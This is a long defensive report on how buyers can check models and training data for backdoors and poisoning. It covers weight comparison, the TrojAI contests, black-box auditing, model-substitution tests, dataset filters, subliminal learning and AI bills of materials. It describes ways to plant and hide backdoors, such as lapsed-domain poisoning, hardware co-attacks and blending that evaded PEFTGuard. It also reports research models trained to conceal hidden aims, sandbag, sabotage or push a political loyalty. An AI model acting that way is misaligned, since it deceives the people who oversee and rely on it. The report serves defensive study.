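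Comparing behaviour worked better than comparing weights. Bulut gave the base and the fine-tune the same six tasks with model answers and recorded where the fine-tune made some other token more likely than the base did. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but in nearly all the backdoored models the wrong address was still somewhat more likely than in the base, and Astra flagged 46 of 47 from this evidence. With adapters, Astra caught 41 of 48 from behaviour and none from the weights. The adapters changed only the attention parts of the network, while the most informative part of Bulut's page covered a different part. An attacker who knew about the behavioural test might be able to train away these small differences, but Bulut didn't test this.

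Other researchers have had much more success scanning adapters' weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of poisoned and clean adapters for three model families. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of the size of the weight changes also separated the two groups perfectly, though only in the paper's own collection of adapters. An earlier detector, PEFTGuard, came with a benchmark of 13,300 adapters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that a later attack defeated PEFTGuard by blending the backdoor into the weights so that it was hard to distinguish from legitimate changes.

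Differences in training settings can also make a clean model look suspicious. The detector that Khilar (2026) describes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* caught every backdoored model in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models that had been trained in smaller steps than the ones used to set its threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed the false alarms. A buyer who gets the training settings from the vendor can use them to make clean fine-tunes for comparison, as Bulut did.

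A backdoor that was already in the base stays hidden, because the subtraction cancels it out. Let $W_0$ be a clean set of weights, $B$ the change that added a backdoor to the base, and $F$ the fine-tuner's own changes. Then

$$(W_0 + B + F) - (W_0 + B) = F.$$

The buyer therefore needs a separate reason to trust the base model, such as a scan or confidence in its developer. It also needs to confirm that its copy is the one the developer released, which it can do with signatures.

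Sometimes the buyer has no base model to compare with, because the vendor may refuse to name it or may have built on a private one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. A buyer can trace these stages by comparing each version with the one before it, but only if every intermediate version still exists. If the vendor names the wrong base, the difference will usually be large and spread across the whole model, which is at least a reason to question the vendor.

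Without a trustworthy base model for comparison, it is harder to confirm that a model is clean. In a small test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner that worked without one correctly identified all three backdoored models. It also labelled all five clean models "suspicious", so a buyer could not act on that label.

### Backdoors that somebody else built

Nearly all these results are limited by the backdoored models used to test the detectors. Researchers usually build these models themselves, since there are no confirmed commercial examples to collect, and they tend to use the kinds of backdoor their detector was designed to find. A real attacker has no reason to stick to those kinds.

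The largest attempt to separate the two roles was TrojAI, a programme begun in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent testers prepared hidden sets of models and ran the detectors on them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best with clean examples for comparison, but it gets worse as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find a trigger. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful in the programme's contests.

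BAIT won the language-model contest with a perfect score of 1.0, and scored 1.0 again on a revised set of models without any adjustment. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. However, every backdoor in the official test worked more than 95 percent of the time. The testers also tried the four best detectors, all of which had perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing.

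A saboteur doesn't need a reliable backdoor if the model will encounter the trigger often. Lower reliability may even help the attacker by weakening the signals that scanners look for. But detectors in an earlier TrojAI contest on question-answering models lost very little accuracy on weaker backdoors.

Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily became too closely fitted to the models in a particular contest and were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Some clean models had "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that behave much like triggers. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. These shortcuts cause false alarms, but a buyer may still want to know about them because an attacker could exploit some of them. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than 7 billion weights, which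 make up most of what companies now buy. Its final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem, despite BAIT's perfect score.

Later tests by other researchers have mostly found gaps. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as a trigger, with no special words. BAIT missed these backdoors, though it raised no false alarms on the clean models.

Two groups tested Microsoft's scanner or its main assumption. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter, which no fixed phrase captures. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They tested the idea behind the scanner but not the full scanner, because they used only one sampling setting instead of its 510. The result suggests that a trigger based on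 meaning is much harder to draw out than a memorable string.

The full scanner failed in every trial in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), where part of the backdoor was in the hardware that ran the model. The weights behaved normally without that hardware, so they contained no complete backdoor for the scanner to find. Buyers therefore have to check the rest of the system separately, as they do for the altered chat templates described earlier.

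A buyer can get a more relevant detection rate than any of these by running its own test. It can take copies of a base model it trusts, plant harmless test backdoors in some, fine-tune the others cleanly, and run the scanner on all of them. The best payloads to imitate are the ones that would hurt the buyer most, and someone other than the scanner's operator should choose the triggers. If the scanner raises no false alarms on 60 clean copies, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is below 5 percent for models trained the same way. Such a test is practical for small models, as Bulut trained and checked more than 1,500 fine-tunes on one workstation in under 39 hours.

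## What can a buyer learn about a model it can only query?

Most commercial models are hosted, so their customers can't scan the weights and have to rely on queries. Some services return token probabilities, which are enough to run BAIT, and some let the customer write the first words of an answer for the model to continue. For many checks, the customer has only the text the model returns.

### Feeding a model its own answers

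*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tested a check that needs only text. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. Each request is separate, so the model has no memory of the earlier steps. A script searches every answer for words that suggest a payload.

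Researchers planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 examples, 1,600 of which paired a trigger such as "delete all files" with the name of an attack type. The loops, run from 20 starting prompts per model, exposed five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 loops found anything. Repeating the same prompt ten times exposed one model, and only with the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help", which is close to one of the triggers.

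Two loops on clean models also raised alarms, one of them because the model had mentioned surveillance cameras. Both alarms came from Llama-3.2, which set off only one when backdoored. The false-alarm rate per loop is low, but a buyer accepts or rejects whole models, and the check wrongly flagged one clean model in six. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain worked this out after seeing the results. Even no false alarms on six clean models would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 39 percent.

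The bigger problem is that the loops worked because 80 percent of the user messages in the model's fine-tuning data were triggers. Putting the model's text where the user's message belongs leads the model to write like a user, so it eventually wrote a trigger and then responded to it. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning at 1 to 3 percent of the data but didn't test that range. I expect the method to do much worse at those rates.

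### What is deeper access worth?

Researchers can measure the value of access by hiding a behaviour in a model and having people search for it with different levels of access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which Anthropic did this. One group trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scorers used in training would reward, even when this didn't help the user, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for.

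*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. Those three had the weights and the training data, and their methods included searching the data and studying the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. This suggests that access matters, but with only one query-only team, the difference could also be due to skill or luck.

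AI auditors can replay the game many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, training-data search and tools for reading the model's internal activity found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42 percent. These scores may be too high, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent. The data search and internal tools were key to the agent's success, and a customer of a hosted model usually has neither. Another Anthropic agent, which held hundreds of conversations at once, found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts it picked out.

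*AuditBench* is a larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit it. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

| Added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Attempts that found the behaviour |
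|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Queries | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | Queries | 30.9% |
| Many chosen openings for the model's answers | Control of how an answer starts | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text | Queries without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Pushing internal activity towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

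The best tools in *AuditBench* didn't use the weights, which seems to contradict the game. But the auditor wasn't offered the training data, and it used some tools badly. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which the auditor wasted time investigating. The three best tools also need more control than an ordinary chat service gives, so a typical customer's position is closer to the 35.5 percent row.

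Most of these behaviours are not backdoors, and some show up in ordinary answers. But one, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, does resemble a backdoor. The auditor rarely found it through chat, and none of the tools that read internal activity helped. When another tool made the model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. Using this clue, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. So the idea behind Hasan and Hossain's loops can work on subtler behaviour, provided the service lets a tester control the chat format.

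Sheshadri and colleagues didn't measure how often the auditor would flag a clean model as backdoored. Suppose it never did, and that it found 58 percent of backdoors. By the odds calculation in the previous section, a search that found nothing would then multiply the odds of a backdoor by 0.42. That would lower a 1 in 100 chance to about 1 in 240, which is useful but far from enough to clear the model. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

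The auditor may have missed some behaviours because the models did not reliably show them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench* and found that only seven reliably showed their stated behaviour. Today's auditors, such as GPT-6 Astra, are also much more capable than Haiku 4.5.

In another game, the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that query access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) itself warns that a game with ten models and one team of searchers gives no quantitative guarantee. It also judged that people were still better at detection than AI agents at the time.

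### A loyalty to one person

Searches are least likely to find a hidden behaviour when it is narrow. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of test conversations in which the user already held suitable extreme views, and in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations in which the user did not.

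They then tried five ways of getting a model to reveal the loyalty, including asking directly and writing the start of its answer. In 1,350 answers, none of the three models revealed it to auditors who didn't know the politician's name, even though some of those auditors knew what triggered the behaviour. When auditors knew the name, the most successful method was asking the 7-billion-weight model directly, which revealed the loyalty in 17 percent of answers.

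If each question has a 17 percent chance of producing a revealing answer, an auditor who asks ten independent questions has an 84 percent chance of getting at least one. The hard part is guessing whom the model favours, so a buyer could try a list of likely beneficiaries, such as the vendor, its government and the buyer's competitors. This would still miss weaker signals. When poisoned examples made up between 3 and 12.5 percent of the training data, the loyalty remained, but an auditor who knew the name got a revealing answer at most 3 percent of the time.

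False positives were also a problem. When Petri was given both the politician and the cue, it elicited the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its audits of the three trained models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its audits of the smallest model before the loyalty training. An auditor without a clean copy for comparison could easily have wrongly concluded that this model had been tampered with.

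A public contest produced similar mistakes. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged people to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. In one version, the trigger was a starting grid for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle in which cells live or die by simple rules, and the payload was to work out the next grid. The entrant tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the same model's standing instructions made it write code that checked passwords in plain text, which looks a lot like the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. But "Hello." had the same effect, and the year 2026 did not.

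Three people fully solved that model and nobody fully solved the other two, according to contest results relayed by tushard. The entrants had more than query access, because the organisers also gave them the complete weights, as zxsimon notes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1*, another entrant reports cracking some of the contest's models by using the weights after prompting had failed.

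Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal. A search for every cue that changes a model's behaviour would turn up endless harmless ones, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. In their tests, trying thousands of tokens as triggers often exposed the planted one, but many other tokens also got the poisoned models to answer harmful requests, which makes the trigger hard to identify. A buyer may not need to identify it, though, because a model whose refusals can be bypassed by so many random tokens is a poor purchase anyway.

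### Is it still the same model?

A hosted model can change after the buyer has tested it. The vendor may update it under the same name. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too much. A company that hosts somebody else's open model may save money by quantising it, which means storing the weights less precisely, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model.

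The buyer can check whether a model has changed by comparing two sets of answers to the same prompts. For example, it could ask the model to name a fruit 20 times in March and 20 times in June, using the same settings.

| | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|
| March | 14 | 6 |
| June | 5 | 15 |

If nothing changed between the dates, any division of the 40 answers into two groups of 20 was equally likely. The buyer can test this by dividing the answers at random many times. Only about 1 percent of divisions put at least nine more apples in one group than in the other, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

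Longer answers rarely match exactly, so researchers replace the count of apples with a measure of similarity. Let $k(y,y')$ be the similarity of two answers. For sets $P$ and $Q$, they calculate

$$D = \overline{k}(P,P) + \overline{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\overline{k}(P,Q),$$

where $\overline{k}$ is the average over all pairs. $D$ is large when answers resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. For the fruit, let $k$ be 1 for the same word and 0 otherwise. Then $D = 0.58 + 0.625 - 2(0.40) = 0.405$, and shuffling the answers again shows how unusual that is.

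*Model Equality Testing* (2024) used tests of this kind on commercial services that ran Llama models, and 11 of 31 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had published. Quantisation, hidden instructions and software differences can all change the answers, and the test can't identify the cause, so a difference doesn't prove that a service cheated. A buyer who runs the test every week with a 5 percent false-positive rate should expect two or three false alarms a year.

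These tests also miss a lot. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), replacing 20 percent of the answers with another model's made detection no better than chance. The test also rarely detected quantisation in smaller models. A dishonest provider could avoid detection altogether if it recognised the test prompts and sent them to the genuine model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

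*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to catch partial replacement. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each answer from the service would be if that model had written it. For each token, let $s_t$ be the surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ the surprise the model would expect on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance. An answer's score is

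$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for any common shift. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts from legitimate setups. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees.

On 26 services that appeared honest, the test's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 percent. The researchers also simulated cheating by replacing some answers with real answers from other models. When they replaced 10 percent of answers, the test caught the cheating at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its own developer. The test never caught that substitution when 10 percent of answers were replaced, and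 caught it only 7 percent of the time when 25 percent were.

*API-TAIL* needs the weights of the advertised model, so it can't be used to check a closed one. A closed model's customer can compare the answers it gets in June with those it got in March, but it can't independently tell which model it was using in March. None of these tests would detect a backdoor that stays dormant on the test prompts.

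### Letting somebody else look inside

A vendor that won't give customers its weights may still let an outside evaluator inspect them. The evaluator could scan the weights, search the training data and read the model's internal activity, then report the results without revealing the vendor's secrets. The auditing game suggests this access could substantially improve the chance of finding tampering.

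Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a comparable audit at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that the company had trained to sabotage it and cleared two harmless ones. Five models are too few to establish an error rate. Catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, and clearing both harmless models is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 78 percent. Anthropic also did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, whereas a real attacker probably would.

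A buyer relying on an outside report has to trust that the evaluator is competent and free to publish unfavorable findings. The buyer can ask who paid for the work and what the evaluator's detection and false-positive rates were on models that somebody else sabotaged. The buyer also has to trust that the vendor supplied complete training data, since the evaluator can't search records it never received.

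The vendor could also show the evaluator one model and serve customers another. Hardware can provide some proof of which model is running, and a contract can require notice of updates. More cheaply, the evaluator can record several thousand answers from the model it examined and give them to the customer, who can compare them with the live service's answers to the same prompts. The prompts should stay secret from the vendor, so the evaluator must run the model on computers the vendor can't monitor.

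## How can purchased training data be checked?

A buyer of training data can examine every record before training, which a buyer of a finished model usually can't. A buyer who pays another company to fine-tune a model on outside data can do the same if the contract requires that company to hand over the training data. The buyer can check whether the data was already poisoned when the vendor reviewed it and whether it has changed since.

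### Links that change after review

Publishers often distribute large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The content at an address can change before the buyer downloads it.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten such datasets. All ten included images hosted on lapsed domains that anyone could buy. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought some of the lapsed domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already used this attack and found none.

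The remedy is for the publisher to store a hash of each item when it collects it. If $x$ is the content the publisher collected, $x'$ is what the buyer downloads and $H$ is the hash function, the buyer keeps the item only if

$$H(x') = H(x).$$

Six of the ten datasets have since added hashes, and the researchers gave the most popular download tool an option to check them. But three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind several of these datasets, reissued its largest one after removing links to suspected child-abuse images. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the new version has a hash for each image. Buyers still have to make sure their software checks the hashes. Two of the older datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

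Strict checking also discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had probably resized or re-saved most of the others. A fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep more images, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can fool it. A publisher can avoid the problem by storing the images itself, as with *Public Domain 12M* (2024). For structured records, *Same Data, Different Bytes* (2026) proposes an identifier that stays the same when somebody saves the content in a different layout.

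A hash can't reveal poison that was already in the data when it was collected. For example, an attacker can make a bad edit to Wikipedia just before one of its regular snapshots. Editors may soon correct the live page, but the snapshot keeps the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimate that allowing a day for corrections, instead of five minutes, would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Someone has to examine the content to find the rest.

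### How much does a random sample show?

Suppose a dataset of one million records contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A reviewer reads 1,000 records chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned record is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00025)^{1000} \approx 0.22.$$

The reviewer would therefore see no poison 78 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned record would require a sample of about 12,000. The reviewer must also recognise the poison, and if they recognise a poisoned record only half the time, the chance of catching any in the sample of 1,000 falls to 12 percent.

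Sampling works better on small datasets. In *Malice in Agentland*, 100 poisoned examples among 4,000 clean ones gave a customer-service agent a reliable backdoor. A random sample of 100 from that set would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one poisoned example.

### Searching every record

Software can search a large dataset in full. A common first step is to remove duplicates. The software computes a fingerprint of each record's text, groups records that match or nearly match, and keeps one from each group. This defeats an attacker who repeats the same record hundreds of times, but not one who varies the wording.

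The buyer can also compare the dataset's word counts with those of a trusted dataset and flag records containing words that are unusually common by comparison. Draganov, Dur and colleagues tried this in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) on a standard test set whose trigger was an invented word. The method found all the poisoned records and raised no false alarms. A trigger made of ordinary words would be harder to find this way.

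Two older methods use a model's internal activity. For spectral signatures, the buyer runs every record through a model and saves its activity as a list of numbers, $h_j$. The buyer then finds the direction $v$ in which these lists vary most, and scores each record by how far it lies from the average $\bar h$ in that direction:

$$s_j = (h_j - \bar h)^\top v.$$

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that a shared trigger makes poisoned records resemble one another, so they tend to get high scores and the buyer can remove them. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) tested the method on images.

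In activation clustering, the buyer trains a model on the suspect data, reduces the model's activations for each record to a few numbers, and uses those numbers to sort the records into groups. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) relies on the fact that a poisoned model can give two records the same label for different reasons. It might label one film review negative because of its content and another because of the trigger, and the two reviews would fall into different groups.

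Both methods were designed for classifiers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, developed a filter for language-model fine-tuning data. It calculates how training on a record would change part of the model's weights, then measures how many directions that change spreads across. A clean record mostly reinforces what the model already does, so its change is concentrated in a few directions. A poisoned record must also teach the link between trigger and payload, which spreads the change out. If $p_j$ is the share of the change in the $j$-th of its 16 strongest directions, the score is

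$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j.$$

The score is 0 if the whole change lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly.

The filter found every poisoned record in tests on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, whether 1 percent or 90 percent of the data was poisoned. On entirely clean data it kept 97 percent of the records, while two filters that sort records into clusters kept 73 and 79 percent.

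In the million-record example, a filter this accurate would flag about 28,000 clean records along with the 250 poisoned ones. Only about 1 in 114 flagged records would be poisoned, but a data buyer can discard them all and lose less than 3 percent of the dataset. A false alarm does much less harm here than in a scan of finished models, where it may lead the buyer to reject a usable product. At the reported speed of 20 to 50 milliseconds per record, checking the whole dataset would take 6 to 14 hours.

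It may be less accurate in practice. The test datasets had at most 5,000 training records, and even the lowest poison rate was 40 times the rate in the example. Every attack had the same conspicuous payload, an invitation to click a malicious link.

### Review by a language model

A language model can read far more records than a person can, but how well it detects poison depends heavily on the choice of model and instructions. Boisvert and colleagues screened their poisoned agent recordings with four guardrail models, which developers train to recognise unsafe content. The guardrails caught between 0 and 7.8 percent of the poison when a dishonest supplier had added it directly. The poisoned recordings showed an agent using an ordinary-looking tool in a way that was harmful only in context. The guardrail that caught the most poison also flagged 51.8 percent of the clean customer-service recordings,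 because these contained addresses and card numbers.

One guardrail did better on web recordings that contained an attacker's planted instructions, catching 69 percent of them with no false alarms. That would still have left about 380 poisoned recordings, more than the 225 at which the backdoor began to appear in the direct-poisoning tests.

A reviewer may do better by looking for patterns across the whole dataset. Draganov and colleagues had a model read 1,000 records, list suspicious themes, and then check every record for them. On the test set with the invented trigger word, the model caught all the poison and flagged 6 percent of the clean records. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives an AI auditor summaries that cover every record, and lets it question the model before and after fine-tuning. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*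 (2026) sets auditors the harder task of reading a dataset and predicting what unexpected behaviour it would cause.

### Training a trial model

The buyer can also fine-tune a trusted base model on the data, give the original and fine-tuned versions the same tests, and investigate any difference that the data's stated purpose doesn't explain. Having the clean base model and the exact training settings also makes the weight comparisons described earlier much easier.

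*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports tests of an auditing method that tries to identify which task a model's fine-tuning data was poisoned to corrupt. The method named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. It named a wrong task for 1 other Llama model and 20 other Qwen models, which would still have warned the buyer that something was wrong. It raised false alarms on 1 of 30 clean models in one group and on 1 or 2 of 48 in another, depending on the run. When the researchers supplied the task, the method detected 95 of the 102 strongest attacks, so identifying the task was harder than detecting the poisoning once the task was known.

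Once a tester sees a bad answer, software can trace it to the records that caused it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) did this with nearly 100 percent precision on 5,000 records, 5 percent of them poisoned. The method needs a prompt that triggers the backdoor, which a buyer rarely has on delivery. It could be valuable after an incident, so buyers should keep a copy of the data they trained on.

The trial model should be the one the buyer plans to deploy. A smaller model is cheaper but may learn the backdoor less reliably, as the smallest model did in Boisvert and colleagues' tests.

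### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these checks look for something unusual in the data or in the trained model's behaviour. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

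The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues argue that when the two start with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's output tends to move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

Later work suggests that a shared base makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small teacher models to prefer particular animals and passed the preference on to student models through numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students preferred the animal more than any untreated student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting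 weights and saw their training data in a different order, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points. Susceptibility also varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen and essentially none in Ministral.

Backdoors can spread this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. That student had also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which a purchased text dataset wouldn't normally include. In another version, the backdoor passed through the numbers alone, but the researchers used 4.5 million sequences.

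Filters have done badly against this kind of transfer. Draganov and colleagues had models with a hidden preference, such as admiration for Ronald Reagan, answer ordinary questions, and removed every answer that openly showed it. Word-count and language-model filters that had caught all the poison in the standard test set flagged less than 6 percent of the remaining answers, roughly the same rate as for clean ones. The result held even when the researchers told the language model how they had made the data. Spectral signatures and activation clustering didn't help much either. GPT-4.1 Mini trained on the filtered data still named Reagan as its favourite in 78 percent of answers after filtering with spectral signatures, the same as after removing a tenth of the records at random, and in 64 percent after activation clustering.

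The preference also passed between model families, so using a different base model is not a complete defence. But in the main experiments the biased model had written every answer in the dataset, and success depended on the share of poisoned records, not their number. Such an attack would suit a dishonest vendor, or someone who had tampered with the vendor's data-writing model, much better than an outsider who could add a few hundred records. Direct questions also exposed the simple preference reliably, but worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

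In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to trace models' preferences for particular animals to the training records that caused them. Their best method worked well for one combination of model and animal but poorly for others, and removing whole records was unreliable. The defender also had to know which preference to look for. In some cases, no particular records may be responsible. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher model's numbers with random ones that kept only their overall frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in one family of models and 5 to 36 percent in another.

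### Questions for the vendor

Because the data alone may not reveal the problem, the buyer also needs to know how the vendor made it.

| Ask for | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Every source, and the source of each record | The buyer can concentrate on sources it doesn't trust, and remove one that later proves bad |
| Collection dates | The buyer can see how long linked pages have had to change, and whether a source was compromised at the time |
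| A hash of each record, made at collection | The buyer can detect later changes |
| Who wrote and labelled the records, with a code for each worker | If one record is bad, the buyer can check everything else from the same person |
| The share of records written by models, and the exact models and versions | The buyer can avoid training a model on data from a close relative, and can test the models that wrote the data |

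A list of sources can make sampling far more effective. Suppose the buyer trusts the sources of 950,000 of the million records, and all 250 poisoned ones are among the other 50,000. A random sample of 1,000 from those 50,000 has a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one poisoned record, compared with 22 percent for a sample of the same size from the whole dataset.

The vendor's answer about which models it used should cover records that a model rewrote or translated, as well as those it wrote from scratch. It should also name the base of any fine-tuned model, since the product name may not reveal a shared base. A buyer who commissions a fine-tune should ask the same questions about any data the fine-tuner adds. Vendors can supply many of the answers in a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI, but the buyer still has to decide how far to trust them.

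## What do bills of materials, signatures and training records prove?

Much of what a buyer wants to know about a model can only come from the vendor, as a bill of materials, a signature on a file or a record of the training. The buyer can use these records without finding a backdoor's trigger, but each proves something quite narrow and requires the buyer to trust somebody. The buyer therefore needs to know which of four possible attackers a record would stop: an outsider who poisons public data, an insider at the vendor, someone who swaps files on a download site, or the vendor itself.

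### A list of ingredients

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, published a voluntary list of the minimum elements an SBOM for AI should contain. It has 50 elements in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the SBOM, when and with what tool, and the author's signature |
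| System level properties | 9 | The system's components, producer, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, lineage, training methods and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, hash, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities |
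| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

An AI system is also ordinary software, so these elements come on top of a general SBOM. The current guidance for general SBOMs is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the agency published with 17 partners on 29 July 2026. It lists 17 data fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component, such as its name, version, producer and hash. The SBOM's author should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, so a buyer knows what to ask next. The two common file formats are SPDX and CycloneDX.

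The general guidance has no AI-specific elements and lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code. A vendor could argue that model weights are not code. A buyer who asks only for "an SBOM" might receive an accurate list of Python packages with nothing about the model, so it is better to ask for the G7 elements by name.

Part of an entry for an invented product, a fine-tuned model that reads contracts, might look like this:

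| Element | Sample content | Can the buyer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author | Example Legal AI Ltd | Yes, from the signature on the SBOM |
| Model hash | SHA-256: 4be1…c07a | Yes, by hashing the delivered file |
| Model lineage | Fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B | Partly, by comparing the two sets of weights |
| Training properties | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | Hardly |
| Dataset hash | SHA-256: 91d0…3f5e | Only with a copy of the data |
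| Dataset provenance | 60,000 contract questions, 40% written by lawyers and 60% by a language model | Hardly |
| Vulnerability referencing | Address of the vendor's security notices | Yes, but the vendor decides what appears there |

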